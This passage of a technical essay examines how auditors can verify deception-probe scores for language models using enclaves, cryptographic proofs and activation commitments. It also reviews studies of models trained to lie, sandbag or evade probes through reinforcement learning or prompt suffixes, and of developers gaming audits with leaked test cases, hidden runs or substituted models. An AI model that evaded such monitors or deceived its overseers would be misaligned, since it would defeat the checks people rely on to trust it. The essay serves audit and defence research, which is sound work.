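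The order of additions can change the result. In the common 16-bit format BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. Solberg notes that the order can change with the GPU program and the number of requests in a batch, so even one machine can give different results for the same input.

To see how far this can move a probe score, suppose that rounding changes the activation from h to h + δ. The logit then moves by w·δ, and

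|w·δ| ≤ |w| × |δ|

where |w| is the length of the vector w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a sense of scale, Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, ran the same small models with different number formats and GPU programs. Features extracted from the activations drifted by a median of 2.1 per cent, and by 6.5 per cent at the 95th percentile.

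If the toy activation drifted by 2.1 per cent, |δ| would be about 0.07. Since |w| is 2.29, the logit would move by at most 0.16 and the score would stay between 0.61 and 0.68. With a drift of 6.5 per cent, the score would stay between 0.53 and 0.75, still above the threshold and far from 0.20. A large model's score should move much less than this bound allows, because unrelated errors mostly cancel. With 8,000 activations, the typical movement is smaller than the maximum by a factor of √8,000, or about 89.

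The two sides can set a tolerance T by measurement. They run the same checkpoint and probe on every kind of machine they expect to use, with different batch sizes, and take the largest difference in the logit. If n independent honest comparisons all fall within T, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of honest comparisons falling outside it is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Liu set a threshold this way from 112 honest runs, which gives a bound of 2.6 per cent on the false-alarm rate. At that rate, re-checking 300 certificates could produce eight false alarms. About 3,000 runs would lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

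A reporter can still lie within the tolerance T. If T is 0.16, a true logit of 0.1 could be reported as −0.05, so the verifier should treat any result within T of the threshold as undecided. The verifier should also check the average difference over many prompts. If honest logits differ by about 0.05 in either direction, the average over 300 prompts should be within about 0.003 of zero, and lowering every logit by 0.02 would be detectable. The calibration runs must first establish whether the two machines differ consistently even when the reporter is honest.

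An integer model would make all this unnecessary, because every honest rerun gives exactly the same logit.

Rescoring a recorded text does not show that the model wrote it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues check whether it did by comparing each recorded token with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model.

### Fingerprints of the activations

Rounding differences between runs would change an ordinary hash of the activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar activations. *TOPLOC* reports that it detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision in its experiments without a false alarm, even across different types of GPU. But *TensorCommitments* points out that the verifier has to repeat the forward pass with the weights to check a fingerprint. TOPLOC is therefore a rerun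 with a compact record of the original activations, which stops the reporter from later changing its account of them.

Passing the fingerprint check does not prove that the reported score is correct. Suppose the check allows each of 8,000 activations to be off by some small amount. In an honest report, the errors point in random directions and mostly cancel in the dot product, but a dishonest reporter could shift every activation slightly in the direction that lowers the score. For a typical probe, these shifts would move the logit about 70 times as far as random errors of the same size. A verifier that has rerun the model should therefore compute the score from its own activations.

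SVIP avoids giving customers the weights. Liu describes its evidence as a secret linear projection of the model's activations, much like a secret probe, which the provider returns on request. A trusted intermediary distributes the secrets, and Anchuri and colleagues note that it has to replace them regularly because a provider posing as a customer could work them out. SVIP is also open to what Liu calls parallel serving, where the provider serves customers with a cheap model and runs the advertised one only when somebody asks for a projection.

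Liu's scheme (April 2026) closes this gap by requiring the provider to commit before anyone asks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

1. The provider applies a public autoencoder to each token's activation at an agreed layer and keeps the 32 strongest features.
2. It puts them in a Merkle tree, along with hashes of the prompt and the answer, and publishes the root with the answer.
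3. The verifier picks token positions at random, and the provider reveals the features there.
4. The verifier compares them with a public library of 96 reference cases, scales each deviation by the normal variation between machines, and rejects the answer if the average is too high.

The verifier needs the library but not the model's weights. Liu tried the test on models of up to 9 billion weights, and it rejected all 17 substitute models. It slowed the provider by at most 2.1 per cent when the provider handled 32 requests together. The reference values come from the library's own prompts, so it is unclear how well the test would work on new prompts from an auditor.

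The commitment does not prove that the features came from this prompt and answer. A provider could answer with a substitute model and run the real one in parallel to fill the tree. In Liu's test, this took 97 per cent as long as honest service, so it would save almost no time. That should deter a provider who wants to cut costs, but a reporter who wants to hide a bad probe score will accept the expense of a second run. To address this, Liu suggests pairing the commitment with an enclave.

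Anchuri and colleagues check the computation more directly. The prover commits to every activation, and the verifier picks one at the output and recalculates it from the values that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those values and repeats the process back to the input. Preparing the evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the check reliably detects only models that behave very differently from the right one. If a reporter altered a single activation in a layer of 5,120, a random path would miss it about 5,119 times out of 5,120. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

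### An enclave with sampled proofs

An enclave can sign every result while the reporter proves only the random sample that the verifier chooses to re-check. The sample in the earlier example was 300 of 10,000 certificates, and the proofs for it would take about 47 minutes at FlashProve's batch speed. With Sable and 4,096-token prompts, they would take nearly eight hours and cost about $19 at the GPU price Solberg uses.

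This works best if the enclave also runs the integer model. The signed logit and the proved logit must then match exactly, and the reporter can't blame a mismatch on rounding. The enclave could also run the floating-point version on the same prompts and certify how far the two sets of scores differ. The verifier could then judge how well the proved results apply to the model that customers use.

Someone must also show that the proof system's commitment was computed from the checkpoint named in the certificates. An enclave can compute the checkpoint's hash and the commitment from the same weights, then sign the pair. Every proof depends on this signed statement, so the verifier should have it produced on a machine that the reporter has never controlled.

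If the model is open or the auditor already holds the weights, a rerun is a better check than a proof because it takes far less compute and covers the floating-point model. The table compares the methods for a probe result.

| Method | What the verifier trusts | Cost | Are the weights secret? | Is the model that ran the model proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chips, the measured program and the machine's physical security | From about 1 per cent to over 100 per cent extra time | Yes | Yes |
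| FlashProve | Cryptography and the proof software | 71 to 93 times prefill | Yes, but not the architecture | No, unless the developer runs the integer version |
| Sable | Cryptography and the proof software | 41 to 50 times its own integer server | No | No, unless the developer runs the integer version |
| Re-execution | The second party | One more forward pass | Not from the second party | Yes, within the tolerance |
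| TOPLOC | Whoever reruns the model, and the measured error rates | A fingerprint, plus one more forward pass | Not from whoever reruns it | Very probably, but this does not establish the score |
| SVIP | The intermediary that issues the secrets | Training for each model, then almost nothing | Yes | No, because the provider can answer checks with another model |
| Committed autoencoder features | The reference library and its calibration | At most 2.1 per cent in large batches | Yes, but some features become public | Only statistically, and not for a provider who runs two models |
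| Enclave with sampled proofs | The enclave for single results, cryptography for the sample | The enclave's cost, plus proofs for about 3 per cent of results | Yes, with a zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the enclave runs the integer version |

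## What a valid certificate leaves unproven about the model

Suppose a developer publishes 200 probe certificates for a new model. Every score is below the threshold and every check passes. The verifier can conclude that this probe gave these scores for checkpoint H on these prompts. The developer would like readers to conclude that the model doesn't deceive its users, which takes four more premises:

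1. On prompts like these, a low score means that the model was not deceiving anyone.
2. The prompts resemble the ones the model receives in use.
3. The developer has not held back less favourable certificates.
4. Customers get checkpoint H, running under similar conditions.

### Whether the probe detects deception

Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the honest example higher.

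Probes can do very well on examples similar to their training data. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), probes told deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90 per cent accuracy in larger reasoning models, but did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

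Kumar also checked what the probe had learned. The training examples came from system prompts that told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The model seems to have answered correctly anyway in 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe flagged those truthful answers as reliably as the actual lies, so it was probably detecting the instruction to lie. An auditor could find that instruction without a probe by reading the prompt. The probe might not flag a model that lies without being told to.

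When Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, the probe's average AUROC for the largest model fell to 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, got 0.983 on the other four, and concluded that narrow training data had caused the failure. But as Kumar acknowledges, the second experiment read the activations at layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, the probe without the extra training data already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. A verifier should therefore ask how the reporter chose the layer named in the certificate.

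Probes are also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar data, but none scored above 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most did well on the new dataset where, as in training, only the system prompt distinguished honest examples from deceptive ones. None scored above 0.706 on the other, where the answers themselves differed. An earlier probe on the larger Llama 3.3 70B had scored 0.964 on that dataset, so model size may matter.

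In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on those three datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong pattern.

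Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such wrong patterns. They had three models play characters, such as a flat-earther, who answer factual questions wrongly. Because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, a probe could score well just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers under the character prompts. In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

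| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character prompt | Right answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, including true answers that disobey the prompt | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

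The top three probes, all from earlier work, seem to have partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. The researchers designed the training data for the last probe, their own, to rule out this mistake, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. They expect that other misleading patterns remain.

They also count a role-played falsehood as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, reasoning that the reader sees the same false statement either way. But a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request deceives nobody in the ordinary sense. A verifier needs to see the definition and the labelled examples behind the label "deception" before relying on it.

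Bad training data can make a probe label true answers false and false answers true. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes trained only on honest contexts scored near 0 on deceptive ones. In an honest context, the model gives the true answer, so a probe can't learn to tell what is true from what the model says. Probes trained on both kinds of context scored 1.000, even on a model trained with rewards to answer falsely every time.

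Auditors can look for these failures by testing a probe on kinds of lie that were not in its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a study designed this way. In one of the new kinds, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful intention. A Laminator-style signed accuracy figure from such a test would support the first premise much better than a figure for the kinds of lie the probe was trained on.

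### Models that learned to lie, or to evade the probe

Lies told on instruction are easy to collect, but a verifier has more reason to worry about a model that learned to lie during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detection of both kinds of lie at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. Detection of lies told on instruction improved with model capability across 31 open models.

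They then trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, deliberately failed maths questions asked in English and denied doing so. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew what they were hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. One established probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models. The researchers' own probe, which uses the "Did you lie?" question, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, although the researchers' selection of examples favoured it.

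Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one of several tools in an audit. A developer who presents low probe scores as proof of honesty is making one of these high-confidence claims.

Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to beat a detector, but a developer might, either on purpose or by rewarding low probe scores in the hope of making the model honest. Kumar describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning lowered a probe's scores to chance while the model kept producing deceptive text. A certificate for such a model would still contain the right checkpoint hash and the true score.

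According to Kumar, work of this kind has tested only the probe used in training, so a new probe might still detect the deception. The verifier should therefore choose or train its probe after the developer has published the checkpoint's hash, and keep the probe secret until the audit is over. This prevents the developer from training against that probe, but not against others like it.

Kumar also cites work in which a string added to the end of a prompt cut a probe's detection rate to almost nothing. An auditor can catch this more easily, because the input commitment covers the added string and the auditor will see it when the reporter opens the commitment.

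### What alarms and clean scores are worth

Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers, wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. The share of alarms that are true is

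95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

These rates are close to those in a well-known published result, in which a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent. At that rate, about 7 per cent of alarms in this example would be true.

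Clean scores look far more reassuring. The probe misses 5 deceptive answers and correctly clears 98,901 honest ones, so only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged answers is deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. But this improvement depends on the detection rate. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent and balanced accuracy were 0.52, like the established probe's score on models trained to lie, the probe would catch only 5 per cent of lies. About 1 in 1,040 unflagged answers would then be deceptive, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from a clean score.

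A claim about the model as a whole depends on the number of flags. With 10,000 prompts, the 95 per cent probe should flag about 100 answers from a model that never deceives and about 109 from one that deceives once in 1,000 answers. Chance moves the total by about 10 either way, so the verifier could not tell the two models apart. With 100,000 prompts, the difference would be about three times the usual variation. The verifier would also need to know the false-alarm rate precisely, since a rate of 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would add about as many flags as the deception.

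### Who chooses the prompts

If the developer chooses the prompts, 200 clean certificates prove very little. The developer can run 10,000 prompts on its own computers, find that the probe flags 5 per cent of them, and certify 200 of the unflagged ones. If the verifier instead chooses 200 of the 10,000 at random, the probe should flag about 10. The chance that it flags none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

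It isn't enough for the verifier to choose the prompts if the developer learns them before it finishes training the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how much damage this can do to audits based on zero-knowledge proofs. They give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims and must prove that its model is accurate. If the insurer has seen the test cases, it can:

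1. Put the test cases in its training data with the correct answers.
2. Add slightly altered copies of each test case, all labelled "deny".
3. Train the model honestly on this data and commit to it.

The resulting model answers the test cases correctly and denies almost everything else. In one experiment, a model passed its audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but scored below 30 per cent on new cases from the same source. Every proof was valid, and the insurer could also have proved that it had followed the training procedure. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the fraud, because the attacker can add extra copies of the test cases until the two datasets look alike.

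Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But a developer who knows an auditor's prompts could similarly train a language model to produce harmless answers, or harmless activations, only on those prompts.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses a public test set, which their designers allow. The cryptography works as intended in all of them, but a proof establishes only how the model behaves on one dataset, and an auditor wants to know more than that.

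Their remedy is to change the order of events. The developer commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the developer proves the result on those cases. For a probe audit, the developer would publish the checkpoint's hash before the auditor drew any prompts. If the auditor draws n prompts, the chance that the share flagged in the sample differs from the true share by more than δ is at most

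2e^(−2nδ²)

In a sample of 10,000 prompts, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the probe's flag rate is more than 2 percentage points (δ = 0.02) below its rate on all such prompts. So if the probe flags 7 per cent of the sample, the auditor can be confident that it would flag no more than 9 per cent of all such prompts. To turn this bound on flags into a bound on deception, the auditor also needs the probe's error rates.

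In most of these schemes, the developer sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit. An enclave can keep the test cases secret, so the auditor can reuse them as long as nobody extracts them from the hardware.

The guarantee also covers only prompts from the source the auditor sampled. An auditor who writes prompts about fraud and sabotage learns how the model behaves on such prompts, which may be rare in ordinary use. The model may recognise them as tests, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 suggests. Prompts sampled from customers' conversations would be more representative, but the customers would have to consent.

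### Certificates that nobody publishes

A developer can also improve its results by running many tests and publishing the best. Suppose a model is not good enough to pass reliably, but random variation gives each run a 5 per cent chance of a favourable result. The chance of at least one favourable result in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 60 runs it is about 95 per cent. The runs might differ in the text the model generates, the layer the probe reads or the checkpoint. Each certificate would be genuine, but a reader who saw only the favourable one would not know about the other 19.

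Medical researchers face the same temptation with unfavourable trials, and register their trials in advance to guard against it. A developer could register a test plan for a probe audit. The plan would fix the checkpoint, the probe, the threshold, the number of runs, the summary to be published and the way the verifier will choose the prompts. The measured program could then enforce it:

1. The developer enters the plan in a public log.
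2. Before each run, the enclave logs the plan's hash and receives a run number and a signed receipt from the log.
3. The enclave runs the model and the probe, then logs the signed record, encrypted if necessary.
4. Once it has a receipt for the record, the enclave releases the score to the developer.

The enclave logs the start of each run as well as its result. If the developer shuts down a run, the log has a numbered entry without a result, which readers can count as a failure.

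The log should also issue the run numbers, because an enclave's own count goes back to 1 after a restart, and a second enclave starts its own count from 1. Saving the count to disk wouldn't help, since the developer could restore an older copy. If the log issues the numbers, 20 enclaves running under one plan share a single sequence.

Readers who know how many runs there were can adjust their standard. With 20 runs, for example, they can keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5 per cent by requiring a result that would occur by luck in only 0.25 per cent of single runs.

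The developer could still register several plans and draw attention to the successful one. The log should therefore list plans by developer and product, not by checkpoint hash, which is easy to change. Someone independent of the developer should run the log, and readers should compare their copies so that the operator can't show them different versions.

Even a perfect log records only certified runs. The developer has the weights and can first test the experiment on an ordinary computer, where it doesn't have to log anything. It can then register a plan it already knows will succeed. Testing in advance helps much less if the verifier chooses the prompts after the developer has registered the plan, so a public log can't replace verifier-chosen prompts.

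### Whether customers get the certified model

A developer could certify one checkpoint and serve another. The served model might be a more heavily rounded version that costs less to run, or one the developer retrained after the audit because customers found the certified model too cautious. The mismatch could also be innocent, if the developer updates the product and leaves the old certificates on its website.

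Luck and colleagues describe a cryptographic solution in which the provider proves, for each answer, that the committed model produced it. But only two of the nine schemes they reviewed keep checking the model after deployment. For a large language model, a more practical option is to serve answers from an enclave too, as *Attestable Audits* does, so that customers can compare the hash of the model behind each answer with the one in the probe certificate. Feature commitments like Liu's give weaker evidence, because a provider can run two models.

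Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail to prove that a safety filter ran. The system issues a fresh attestation for every response, and each attestation took about 0.1 seconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. Running inside the enclave also made the responses 25 to 38 per cent slower. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable for a chatbot.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the enclave contained the program that calls the filter, but the language model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard ran on other companies' servers. The enclave can verify that it contacted the genuine server, but not which weights that server used. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust those services. A developer could similarly attest only the gateway in front of its model and advertise the whole service as attested, so the customer should check that the attested program loads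 the weights itself.

The AI agent that the filter supervises runs inside the enclave, but the hardware doesn't measure it, because its developer wants to keep it private. A flaw in the measured program might let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers supply only prompts and no executable code. A serving program for a closed model should be equally strict about what the developer can add after measurement.

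The filter's code has to be public so that users can verify it, but this also lets a dishonest developer study it and find harmful responses that it will pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. A public probe has the same weakness. The filters also made many mistakes when nobody was attacking them. Only 59 per cent of the content that Llama Guard 3 flagged was unsafe, and a fact-checking filter missed 19 per cent of false statements. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for filters that the research community regards as best practice. Deception probes have no comparable standard yet, judging by how often new tests have overturned earlier results.

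A model with the right weights can still behave differently depending on where a company deploys it, as Tlaie and Farrell note. Kumar's probes were also highly sensitive to the setting. When the 27-billion-weight model was instructed in a system prompt to sound robotic, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.429. Tlaie and Farrell argue that access to a model's internals lets evaluators find harmful capabilities regardless of the setting, which may be true of techniques other than these probes. A company that builds a product on the model will usually write its own system prompt, so a certificate issued under the auditor's prompt may not apply to that product. The serving record should therefore include a hash of the system prompt, and the audit should cover the system prompts that customers actually use.

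The serving enclave could also run the probe on live conversations and publish a signed daily count of how many answers it checked and how many it flagged, without any conversation having to leave the enclave. The prompts would be representative because they would come from actual users, and the scores would come from the model in use. However, the probe would still make errors, and the developer would have an ongoing reason to train the next version to score well on it.

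Customers can verify only the answers they receive. A developer could run the attested service for auditors and cautious clients and an unattested one for everyone else, and no attestation quote can show that the second service does not exist.
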